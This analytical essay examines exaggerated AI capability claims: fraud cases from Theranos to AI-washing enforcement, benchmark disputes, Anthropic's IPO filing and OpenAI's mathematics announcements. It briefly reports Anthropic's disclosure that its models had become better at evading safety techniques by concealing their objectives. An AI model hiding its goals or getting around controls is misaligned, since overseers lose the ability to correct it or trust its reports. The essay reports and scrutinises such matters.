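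Holmes's use of drug companies' logos is the clearest evidence that she acted knowingly. She admitted that she had personally put the logos of Pfizer and other drug companies on favourable reports about the device. In emails to the pharmacy chain Walgreens, she described the reports as independent validation by those companies. The drug companies' representatives testified that the companies had neither validated the technology nor approved the use of their logos. Holmes and Balwani also knew that Theranos was short of money. In November 2013 he told her that it had $15 million left and was spending up to $2 million a week, enough for about two months.

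Some basic checks would have exposed these claims, although a victim's carelessness does not legally excuse fraud. A Pfizer representative testified that Theranos had given evasive answers to technical questions and that the two companies had no meaningful dealings after 2008, so a call to Pfizer would probably have discredited the report that carried Pfizer's logo. Lisa Peterson, who worked on a $100 million investment for a wealthy family's firm, agreed under cross-examination that the firm had not hired outside experts or called Walgreens. The investors had worried about upsetting Holmes and losing their place in the deal.

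Organisations with technical staff had noticed problems. The Press Herald reported that regulatory officials in the military raised concerns while Mattis was personally pushing for the device. But the investors heard about Pfizer and the military from Theranos and took the names as endorsements.

*The Wall Street Journal* exposed Theranos in October 2015, with help from former employees. Fortune (2018) recounts that the newspaper's reporting revealed the company was running at least some tests on competitors' machines. Federal laboratory inspectors arrived unannounced that autumn and found failings that put patients in "immediate jeopardy". By then Theranos had raised more than $700 million.

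A jury convicted Holmes on four counts, all involving investors. It could not agree on the charges involving three investors who had bought shares in 2013. It acquitted her of defrauding patients, though popular accounts sometimes say she went to prison for giving patients false results. A separate jury convicted Balwani on all twelve counts, including those involving patients. The judge sentenced Holmes to 135 months and Balwani to 155, and ordered them to repay $452 million.

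On appeal, the defendants argued that former employees had given expert opinions without the scrutiny that experts normally face. In *USA v. Holmes* (2025), the Ninth Circuit partly agreed but upheld the convictions because the other evidence was so strong. Judge Nguyen noted that prosecutors had presented many kinds of lies, not only lies about what the device could do. For example, jurors could understand without knowing blood chemistry that Pfizer had not written a report bearing its logo. The court refused a rehearing in December 2025, and the Supreme Court petition followed in May 2026.

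### Props, edited videos and hidden workers

Theranos's dummy run was one way to stage a demonstration. The table gives an example of each of the other main methods.

| Method | Example | Did it lead to a finding of fraud? |
|---|---|---|
| A prop presented as a working product | Nikola's electric truck | Yes. A jury convicted founder Trevor Milton in 2022. President Trump pardoned him in 2025. |
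| A scripted video | Tesla's 2016 self-driving video | No. An engineer described the filming in a lawsuit that Tesla settled in 2024. |
| An edited video | Google's 2023 Gemini video | No. The video drew criticism but no fraud charge. |
| Hidden human labour | Nate's shopping app | Prosecutors charged founder Albert Saniger in April 2025. Charges are not findings. |

When the American start-up Nikola unveiled its truck in 2016, its founder, Trevor Milton, told the audience that it fully worked, but it could not move under its own power. For a video that Nikola released in 2018, a crew towed the truck up a slope in Utah and let it roll down. Hindenburg Research, an investment firm that was betting on a fall in Nikola's share price, correctly reported this in 2020. Nikola replied that it had never said the truck in the video was driving under its own power. That was literally true, but fraud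 law also covers statements that mislead by leaving out what the audience needs to know. Nikola agreed in 2021 to pay the SEC $125 million. The law firm Quinn Emanuel cites the settlement as a precedent for AI cases. Milton's trial covered many other statements, so the verdict does not show what the jury thought of the video alone.

Tesla's video showed a car driving through Californian streets and parking itself. The opening text said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Ashok Elluswamy, who ran Tesla's driver-assistance software, testified in 2022 in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. He said that the car had followed a route Tesla had mapped in three dimensions beforehand, that drivers had taken over during practice runs, and that a test car had hit a fence while trying to park. He also said that the aim was to show what Tesla could build, not what customers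 could already buy. The final run may have been genuine, but the video misleadingly suggested that the car could do the same on roads Tesla had not prepared for.

In Google's 2023 video, the AI model Gemini appeared to watch a person's hands and talk about what it saw in real time, but Google had given it still images and typed prompts. Gemini seemed to recognise rock, paper, scissors from live gestures, but it had received pictures of all three gestures together and a hint that they formed a game. A note under the video disclosed that Google had cut delays and shortened answers, and a separate post for developers gave the actual prompts. Gemini did produce the answers, so Google overclaimed the speed and ease of the conversation more than the model's ability to interpret pictures. Google and its competitors have since released assistants that can hold spoken conversations about live video,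 but that does not make the 2023 video accurate.

Nate's app promised to complete a purchase on any shopping site with one tap. Saniger raised more than $40 million after telling investors that AI did the work. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that, according to the indictment, the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines filled in the orders by hand. CBS News also reported that Saniger had pitched a system that could handle 10,000 transactions a day, and that Nate set up a second call centre when a storm hit the Philippines in October 2021.

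The Justice Department alleges that Nate had a dashboard showing its automation rate and that Saniger restricted access to it, telling people the figures were a trade secret. If proven, this would be strong evidence of intent, because Saniger presumably knew the rate he was hiding. The excuse would have sounded reasonable, since honest companies also keep trade secrets.

Many AI companies employ people to correct errors or handle unusual cases, which is not deceptive in itself. An investor who knows how much of the work people do can judge whether that share is likely to fall. Saniger allegedly concealed that people were doing essentially all of it.

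### When a false claim is fraud

In US law, fraud generally requires a false or misleading statement of fact that is material and made with intent to deceive. A statement is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Intent means the speaker knew the statement was false. In civil cases, most courts also accept recklessness, such as ignoring obvious signs that the statement was false.

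Suppose a start-up's software completes 40% of purchases without human help. If the founder, who has seen that figure, tells investors that it completes 95%, the claim is a false statement of fact and very likely fraud. If she calls the software "revolutionary", she is probably not liable, because courts assume investors do not rely on vague praise. If she says she expects to reach 95% next year, she has made a forecast, which is not a lie just because it turns out to be wrong. But it can be fraudulent if her engineers have told her that 50% is the most they can manage and she believes them.

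In 1995, Congress gave forecasts extra protection in private lawsuits. A listed company is generally not liable for a forecast if it attaches specific warnings about what could go wrong, or if investors cannot prove that it knew the forecast was false. The protection doesn't cover statements about the present, so warnings would not protect the founder's claim of 95%. The protection also doesn't bind the SEC, which in August 2026 settled *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili*, a case alleging that an AI start-up and its founder had misrepresented the company's revenue forecasts, valuation and customer demand.

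The burden of proof varies with the law that the accuser uses:

| Type of case | Who brings it | Is proof of intent necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fraud | Justice Department | Yes, beyond reasonable doubt |
| Civil securities fraud | SEC or investors | Yes, though recklessness usually suffices |
| Misconduct by investment advisers, and some false statements in share offerings | SEC | No, carelessness is enough |
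| Deceptive advertising | FTC | No |
| False statement in the registration document for a share sale | Investors who bought the shares | No, if they sue the company itself |

Many companies settle without admitting wrongdoing, as Theranos and Holmes did with the SEC in 2018, four years before the jury's verdict. Investors who sue for securities fraud must also prove that the deception caused them a loss.

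### Enforcement against AI washing since 2024

Quinn Emanuel describes the AI cases as old fraud principles applied to a new sector. The SEC brought the first two in March 2024, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions. According to Fortune (2024), Delphia claimed that its AI could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". Global Predictions advertised itself as the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC found that neither had the capabilities it advertised. They paid a total of $400,000, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). The SEC relied on rules that do not require intent, so its findings that the claims were false do not show that anyone lied.

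In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said that the system removed the need for human order-takers, but people were helping with the vast majority of orders. The SEC imposed no penalty because of Presto's cooperation and poor finances.

The FTC has concentrated on what companies tell customers. DoNotPay called its service "the world's first robot lawyer" but had never tested whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The company paid $193,000. Evolv sold AI scanners to schools, promising that they would detect weapons and ignore harmless objects. The FTC alleged that the scanners missed weapons, including a seven-inch knife that a student later used in a stabbing. Evolv paid no fine but had to let some schools cancel their contracts. This was also a security failure,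 because a school that trusts a scanner may stop looking for weapons in other ways.

A company can pay far less than the headline penalty. The FTC accused Air AI of misleading small businesses about growth, earnings and refunds, and obtained an $18 million judgment in 2026. CFO Dive reports that the FTC suspended most of the judgment because Air AI and its operators could not afford it, and that they will pay $50,000, or about 0.3% of the total.

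Criminal penalties are harsher, but they do not closely follow the size of the loss. Shaukat Shamim, the founder of YouPlus, told investors that his company had built AI software when it was using manual labour. He also fabricated financial documents. He pleaded guilty and received a 30-month sentence for raising about $6.4 million by fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Startup Founder Gets 30 Months for Defrauding Investors* (2025). In November 2025 another founder, who had purportedly sold AI software for automating business tasks, received a one-year sentence for a $40 million fraud, according to Eslinger's *AI Startup CEO Gets 1-Year Sentence For $40M Fraud* (2025). Judges also weigh cooperation, guilty pleas and personal circumstances, so a founder cannot easily predict the punishment from the amount of money involved.

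The largest recent case concerns allegedly invented customers and revenue more than AI capability. In April 2026 prosecutors unsealed charges against the former chief executive and finance chief of iLearningEngines, which sold what it called an AI training platform and had reached a market value of $1.5 billion. Futurism quotes the allegation that the company faked "virtually all its customer relationships and revenues". The AI label may have helped attract investors, but inventing customers would be fraud in any industry. *How A Founder's AI Pitch Deck Can Become A Crime Scene* (Walter, 2026) reports that one charge, running a continuing financial crimes enterprise, carries a maximum sentence of life in prison. *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (Debevoise, 2026) says AI companies should expect scrutiny even over conventional accounting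 fraud.

Other recent cases count as AI washing only loosely. The SEC charged a Texan start-up with misrepresenting its technology in a $4.2 million share offering, but it also charged the former chief executive with hiding her criminal convictions (*C-Hear, Inc.; Adena Harmon*, 2026). In September 2026 the SEC sued over fake AI trading schemes that, according to Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026), cost hundreds of small investors more than $15 million. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) describes one scheme whose organisers impersonated real financial advisers in WhatsApp groups and took $12.5 million from over 300 people. The scheme's AI trading signals never existed. Counting all of these cases as AI washing overstates how often the authorities have tested a claim about what a real AI system can do.

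David Woodcock, the SEC's head of enforcement, told Reuters in October 2026 that the agency was examining what AI companies disclose to investors and would continue to do so. Reuters named no company under examination. SEC staff had advised in 2024 that claims about AI's prospects need a reasonable basis, but that advice created no new rule.

The agency has also been bringing fewer cases. The SEC (2026) reported 348 enforcement actions and about $1.1 billion in monetary relief for the year to September 2026. Of those actions, 113 followed automatically from earlier convictions or court orders. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) calls this a continued decline, though SEC leaders reject case counts as their measure of success. The totals do not separate AI cases, so they cannot show whether a company that exaggerates its AI is now more or less likely to face charges.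 Two-thirds of the new cases named at least one individual, which matters for deterrence because a founder still owes a personal penalty if the company goes bankrupt.

### How investors respond to exaggerated AI claims

*Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) offers some evidence from China that many investors do not see through AI washing, at least at first, so companies may gain from it. The paper covers listed companies outside finance from 2018 to mid-2025 and scores each on how far its talk about AI exceeds its real investment. Shares in the companies with the highest scores rose more than expected soon after the companies published their claims, then fell back over the following six to twelve months.

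Long-term institutional investors tended to sell when a company's talk exceeded its spending, while short-term investors bought because of the rhetoric. Managers who plan to sell their shares within a few months have a reason to exaggerate, because the price rises at first and falls later. Whoever still holds the shares then bears the loss, and they may not be the people who made the claim.

The score measures a mismatch, though, which doesn't prove that a statement is false. A company that rents a good AI model cheaply may talk about AI a lot and invest little. Another may honestly announce an ambitious plan, see its shares rise, and then fall short. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) acknowledges that separating a legitimate vision from misrepresentation requires comparing specific claims with specific evidence. It also cites a 2025 study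 by Li that found short-term share gains after companies packed their disclosures with AI terms. Those gains could reflect real news about AI as well as hype.

Evidence on private companies is thinner because their shares have no daily price. Nisli (2026) argues on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog that the AI label has become a "pricing mechanism" in venture capital and that valuations rise with exaggeration. The Nate and YouPlus cases show that founders have raised money by exaggerating their use of AI, but not what their companies would have been worth without the label.

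### Anthropic's sale of shares

Fraud law covered Anthropic while it was private, just as it covered Theranos, whose shares never traded on an exchange. On 19 November 2026, Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, in what the Associated Press called the largest such offering on record (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, investors who can trace their shares to the offering may now sue over any material false statement in its registration document, without having to show that Anthropic lied or was careless. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can defend themselves by proving that they investigated properly, but the company itself does not have this defense.

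An investor who paid the $83 offer price and sold for $60 after a false statement came to light could claim up to $23 a share. Anthropic could reduce that amount by proving that something else caused part of the fall. Someone who later paid $120 for one of the same shares and sold it for $60 could also claim no more than $23, because the law calculates damages from a purchase price no higher than the offer price. If the price never falls below $83, a false statement costs the company nothing under this section. The offering included 980 million shares, so a fall to $60 could in theory expose Anthropic to claims of about $22.5 billion, far more than any regulator has obtained in an AI-washing case.

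Shareholders can also sue over what Anthropic says after the sale, whether in a benchmark announcement or a financial report, if they can prove that it misled them intentionally or recklessly. Courts usually presume that buyers in a large public market relied on the share price and that the price reflected the company's statements, so thousands of shareholders can sue together. Forecasts are a partial exception. The 1995 protection covers them once a company reports to the SEC, but not in an initial public offering or while the company is private. Going public has therefore increased Anthropic's legal risk from false claims about its current models, while giving it more protection for predictions about future ones.

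*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the registration document's roughly 300 pages describe risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow its intentions might decline as a result. It also warned that misbehaving models could undermine its safety research, since its models do a growing share of that work.

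The State of AI argues that Anthropic used to risk little by making such warnings, which even helped its brand, but that it now makes them under legal liability. This is partly right, because claiming an invented dangerous capability to impress investors would now put a false statement in a registration document. But securities law gives a company much more reason to mention a doubtful risk than to leave out a real one, since investors sue over risks the company did not disclose. A long list of risks is therefore weak evidence that managers expect any particular one.

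The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, makes the opposite complaint, that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger to sound like a normal company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. An investor who reads that the technology "could" pose existential risks would not guess a figure that high. But Amodei's estimate is public and is an opinion about the future, so a shareholder would struggle to show that the wording was deceptive.

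The wording of a risk warning matters more when the event has already happened. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit allowed shareholders to pursue a case against Facebook because the company had described the misuse of users' data as a possibility after the misuse had occurred. An AI developer takes a similar legal risk if it warns that its models "may" evade controls when its own tests have shown them doing so. Anthropic avoided this in at least one passage, writing that criminals had "already" used AI in high-profile cyberattacks.

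This doesn't mean that anyone outside the company has confirmed what its models can do. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. Shareholders also have little power to discipline managers by voting, because the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Apart from selling their shares, their main remedy if a claim proves false may be a lawsuit.

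### Why the court record leaves out most companies

Courts see a skewed sample of exaggerated claims, weighted towards companies that failed or were small. Theranos and Nikola collapsed. Joonko, an AI recruitment start-up, was already bankrupt when the SEC and federal prosecutors announced charges against its founder, according to Global Relay's *SEC and SDNY signal eyes on AI-washing fraud*. Delphia, Global Predictions, YouPlus and GenesisAI were small. GenesisAI raised little more than $5.3 million over about four years, according to Investment Executive's *AI startup misled investors*.

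A case is easier to bring after a company fails, because investors who have lost money complain, former employees have less reason to stay loyal, and administrators may open the company's files. Suppose that 100 start-ups make equally false claims about a prototype, and 20 of them get it to work before the money runs out. Investors in those 20 have profited and have no loss to sue over. The court record will contain some of the 80 failures and probably none of the 20 successes, so anyone who studied only the convictions would overestimate how often exaggeration leads to ruin.

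Size also protects companies. A large AI developer usually has a real product, so the dispute is about how good it is, which is harder for a judge or jury to decide than whether it exists. Its lawyers review public statements, and it can afford to fight or settle. Large companies are still sued, as Apple was in 2025 by shareholders who alleged that it had overstated how soon it could deliver AI features for its Siri assistant. Such suits often follow a fall in the share price, and many end without a ruling on whether the allegations are true.

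Neither the scarcity of judgments against leading AI developers nor the convictions for small frauds is evidence of how accurately the leading developers describe their systems. Prosecutors learned of Nate's automation dashboard by investigating the company. A developer that nobody investigates can keep similar records private, so outsiders have to test its claims by other means.

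## What repeat tests show about benchmark and mathematics claims

Outsiders can repeat a developer's tests even when they cannot see its records. In the best-known disputes over AI benchmarks, the developer's score was accurate for some version of the model under some conditions, and repeat tests showed how much the score depended on those conditions.

### How an accurate score can mislead

Contamination occurs when a model has trained on questions that later appear in its test. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions on a 100-question benchmark, but has memorised the answers to 20 of them from its training data. It will score 68%, with 20 correct answers from memory and 48 from the other 80 questions. This can happen without cheating, because test questions spread across the web and developers train on much of it. *The Benchmark Trap* describes a subtler problem with SWE-bench, a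 benchmark of software-engineering tasks. Critics suspect developers of choosing training examples that closely resemble the test questions. A model trained this way may never have seen a test question, but its score would still overstate how well it would do on other programming work.

A developer can also raise its score by testing many versions and publishing the best result. Suppose it privately tests 27 versions that are all equally good, and luck moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest of the 27 scores will be about 20 points above the true level. On a retest, the winning version would probably lose most of that lead.

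Larger computing budgets have a similar effect. If a model solves a hard problem in 10% of attempts, and testers give it credit when any of eight independent attempts succeeds, its measured success rate rises to 57%. A customer who pays for one attempt will get a correct answer only 10% of the time. The customer may also be using a different model, since developers sometimes test one version and release another.

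Three cases from 2023 to 2025 show how large the gaps between claims and repeat tests can be. The models are long obsolete, so the cases are not evidence of what AI can do now.

| Claim | Developer's figure | Later figure | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath | Over 25% | About 10% | Probably a larger computing budget and a different version |
| Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena | 2nd place | 32nd place | Meta entered a version it had not released |
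| OpenAI's GPT-4 on the US bar exam | About the 90th percentile | About the 62nd percentile | A weak comparison group |

FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems Epoch AI commissioned from expert mathematicians. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, an executive said the model had scored above 25% with "aggressive" computing settings. Epoch tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI had used more computing power, better tools around the model, or a different selection of problems. ARC Prize, which had tested an early o3, confirmed that the released version was a different model. OpenAI's December chart had also shown a lower score, close to Epoch's, so the company had partly disclosed that 25% was a best case.

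OpenAI had also paid for the creation of FrontierMath, and *The Benchmark Trap* reports that both organisations agreed to keep this secret until the o3 announcement. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. The secrecy gave outsiders good reason to distrust the score, but it is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the test, so the paper goes too far when it concludes that such a deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". Memorisation would not explain the gap well either, because the released model would probably have memorised the answers too.

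LMArena is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, which its announcement called experimental. The version that people could download came 32nd. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before launching Llama 4. LMArena replied that any developer could ask for private tests. Equal access answers the charge of favouritism, but a developer that tests 27 variants still benefits more from luck than one that tests a single model.

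The main problem with GPT-4's reported 90th-percentile result on the bar exam was the comparison group. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, repeated the multiple-choice part and got the score OpenAI had reported. But the percentile came from comparing GPT-4 with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July. Martínez estimated that GPT-4 would rank at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates, and the 42nd on the essays alone.

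A developer's figure can also be accurate but misleading. ARC Prize itself measured GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and the figure was misleading only because OpenAI set it beside scores from a different harness.

Repeating a test does not help if it measures the wrong thing. *The Benchmark Trap* cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, just under half of which had no argument or evidence that they measured the intended ability. Running one of those again could confirm a model's score without showing whether the model has that ability.

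None of these repeat tests could show what the developers intended. In the Llama case, the evidence about intent came from Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who told an interviewer that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* treats this as an admission of manipulation. His statement deserves weight because he was a senior insider, but Meta's test logs and emails would be better evidence of who decided what, and why.

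### From old solutions to new theorems

When a company announces that its AI has solved an open mathematical problem, it claims that the proof is correct, that the result is new, that the AI did the work, and, unless the company credits someone else, that the ideas are the AI's own. Any of these claims can be false while the others are true.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, objected that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the solutions. Weil deleted the post. Finding the papers was still useful, since Bloom had missed them, and Weil may have misunderstood what "open" meant on the site.

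OpenAI's next big announcement held up better. At the end of July 2026, it published ten results by Astra, a model then in development, in a paper of nearly 250 pages. It said the model's output cost $2,000. It also said in its press release that the problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Howlett reported in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that mathematicians soon identified recent progress on two of them.

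One of the two results was about how tightly balls can be packed in spaces of 1,000 or more dimensions. Astra improved the best estimate, but the proof depended on an argument that Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator had published in 2016. The paper presented the argument as Astra's own. Miller accused OpenAI of misconduct and said its treatment of earlier work was deliberate.

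The other result concerned groups, which are sets of mathematical objects that combine in an organised way. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, meaning that simpler groups can approximate it in a particular sense. Astra proved that at least one group is not. The key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology, who co-authored both papers, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

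The complaints were about novelty and credit, not the truth of the theorems. A theorem built from existing ideas can still be new, as this one was. The inflated claim, which OpenAI later reworded, was that nobody had made progress for a decade. In a reply quoted in *OpenAI下一代AI模型Astra数学成果遭抄袭指控* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the company took responsibility for the results being correct, maintained that they met the usual standards for human mathematicians, and promised minor updates to the paper.

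Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, told Howlett that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit earlier ideas in the paper, and blamed "the big PR machine" for the exaggeration. If he is right, the people who wrote the press release may not have known what the paper's authors knew. The press release is equally consistent with Miller's explanation that the company deliberately disregarded other people's work.

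### A proof that anyone can check

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that a smooth flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can develop a singularity (a point where the equations break down) in a finite time. The question had been open for about 90 years, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for an answer. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model.

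The written proof is 166 pages long. Nobody had publicly said they had read it all when the mathematician Gamburd discussed it soon afterwards in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026). Mathematicians could be confident in the result because OpenAI had also published a 616,000-line version in Lean, a programming language for proofs.

A Lean proof consists of definitions, a theorem and every step of the argument, all written as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the previous ones by fixed logical rules. The check does not depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents took about 88 hours to find the proof and that Astra took another 17 to translate and verify it. Anyone can rerun the check on their own computer without access to OpenAI's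 model.

An author could still try to hide a gap in a Lean proof by using the keyword "sorry", which marks a step as unproved, or by adding new assumptions as axioms. Both are easy to detect because Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, including any use of "sorry". People still need to read the final theorem and its definitions and confirm that they match the problem the author claims to have solved. This takes care, but the theorem's statement is far shorter than its proof.

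A Lean proof is therefore close to ideal verifiable disclosure, because OpenAI could have withheld it but could not have forged it. The proof is valid however many attempts it took, but choosing the best of many attempts limits what the success shows about reliability. If a method works once in every thousand attempts, 10,000 independent attempts are almost certain to include a success. OpenAI set its agents to work on all six open Millennium Prize problems, and that day it announced a solution to one.

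Some early scepticism was out of date almost immediately. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, contrasted OpenAI's press call with the Lean proofs that two rival mathematicians had published for their own related results. But OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), dated the same day, links to both the paper and the Lean code, which was the part of the release that outsiders could check without trusting the company. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, drew attention to the formal proof the next morning.

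### What the proof checker does not check

Lean confirms that a theorem is true, but the accompanying paper can still be wrong because its argument may differ from the one in the code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) demonstrates this with a deliberately bad proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 it gives −1, while the original expression gives 1.

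They asked ChatGPT, running Astra, to turn that argument into Lean. It returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Someone who knew only that the code had passed might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One step in the paper controls the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The matching step in Lean needs *m* + 5, so it proves something slightly weaker. The functions have derivatives of every order, and Lean accepted the complete proof, so the weaker step was enough for the theorem. Elsewhere, the code uses a different argument and reaches a different bound.

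They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that the paper needs the same scrutiny as any other. They also prove that no computer program can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case and gives little indication of how often translations go wrong in practice. In their example, Astra found the mismatch between *m* + 4 and *m* + 5 in under four minutes when asked to compare the two versions, so AI may make this kind of checking easier too.

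A proof checker also does not show whether anyone understands the proof. Gamburd contrasts OpenAI's 166 pages with a related proof by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They had also used AI, but Buckmaster explained the main ideas to the mathematician Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies that this problem is older than AI. The human proof that classifies finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb.

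### Objections that accept the capability

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published three days after OpenAI's announcement, presents a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week. The medallists object to companies using famous problems as benchmarks. They write that companies rush to announce solutions, leaving no time for a proper write-up or for citing earlier work, and that mass-producing answers could damage a field whose main aim is understanding.

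The medallists open their declaration by accepting that language models can now "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics", and they do not accuse the companies of exaggerating what AI can do. They had the expertise to dispute the capability and, given their anger, a motive, so their concession is good evidence that it is real. Tao had been publicly optimistic about AI for years. He had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier, according to Howlett in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*.

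In a September column for MIT Technology Review, *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender asked whether the summer's announcements were breakthroughs or just marketing. According to a Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *Авторки MIT Technology Review закликали критично оцінювати заяви про ШІ* (2026), they argued that Astra's results had proved less novel than they first appeared. They also cited a joint statement in which hundreds of mathematicians warned that the industry has a commercial motive to exaggerate.

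Gebru and Bender were right about the July press release. But a motive to exaggerate does not show that a particular claim is exaggerated, and anyone could have checked the Navier–Stokes proof in the two weeks before their column appeared. They also point out that mathematics and programming suit AI companies because a machine can check the answers. This is a good reason not to assume that AI will be equally strong in subjects where its work is harder to check. It is also why claims about theorems deserve more trust than most other capability claims.

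On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 files of mathematics. The Association for Human Mathematics, which mathematicians had launched the month before, called this "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power". AHM (2026) complained that nobody had asked for the work, and that OpenAI had ignored an advisory group that had told companies not to test advanced problems on internal models. It also described the papers as "purporting" to contain solutions, but did not identify an error in any of them. A release of this size still creates a burden, because even if every proof is correct, people have to work out which results are new, which matter and whose ideas they use.

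### Whose ideas, and how much human help

Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on problems related to Navier–Stokes for almost a year, relying heavily on Anthropic's Claude and on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They had a breakthrough on 15 August. In a statement quoted by Willison, Buckmaster says OpenAI eventually agreed that it had sent its first prompt only after information about their work had reached it. OpenAI says it began on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. A company can learn from such a rumour which problems are worth a very large computing budget, even if it learns none of the steps of a proof.

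In the dispute over credit, OpenAI offered to wait for Buckmaster to publish, or to let him write the paper about its result, but it would not invite Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor.

Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on the Codex sessions into which he and Alpöge had put all their drafts. He was told that the model did not look up user data, and got no answer when he asked again about training. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) found no evidence that the model had trained on the drafts. But OpenAI could not initially rule out that de-identified data derived from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations about the proof's origins.

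Thom raised the same question about the soficity result. He had discussed unpublished work with ChatGPT for months, and he asked OpenAI whether the model had been trained on those conversations or could access them as it worked. 凤凰网's *OpenAI再爆惊天丑闻，窃走20年成果，顶级数学家怒了* (2026) accuses OpenAI of theft in its headline, but reports that OpenAI's Mark Sellke replied that this had not happened. Thom's published papers already contained the ideas that Astra combined, so the resemblance could have come from the public literature. Rerunning the proof in Lean cannot show which explanation is right, because the code would be the same either way.

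A repeat test also cannot show how much people helped. OpenAI describes the Navier–Stokes proof as "produced by an internal OpenAI system", while Quanta Magazine describes agents working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Both descriptions can be true, since people chose the problem and launched the agents, and the agents produced the proof. The mathematical strategy also drew on earlier human work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years constructing similar singularities by hand for simpler fluid equations, and Gamburd writes that the machine assembled its strategy from this kind of human programme.

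Gamburd describes a much stricter test of independence proposed by the mathematician Peter Sarnak. Testers would give an AI a famous conjecture by Srinivasa Ramanujan, with no outside data or theory, and ask whether it is true. Sarnak expects the AI to fail. The result would not settle the dispute with OpenAI, since human mathematicians also depend on theories that others developed.

A fairer test of autonomy would let the AI use published mathematics but have outsiders choose new problems, write the prompts and record every intervention. This would show how much help the system needs now. An investigator would still need OpenAI's logs to find out what its staff typed between 1 and 5 September, or what was in the model's training data.

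## What outside tests showed about Claude Mythos Preview

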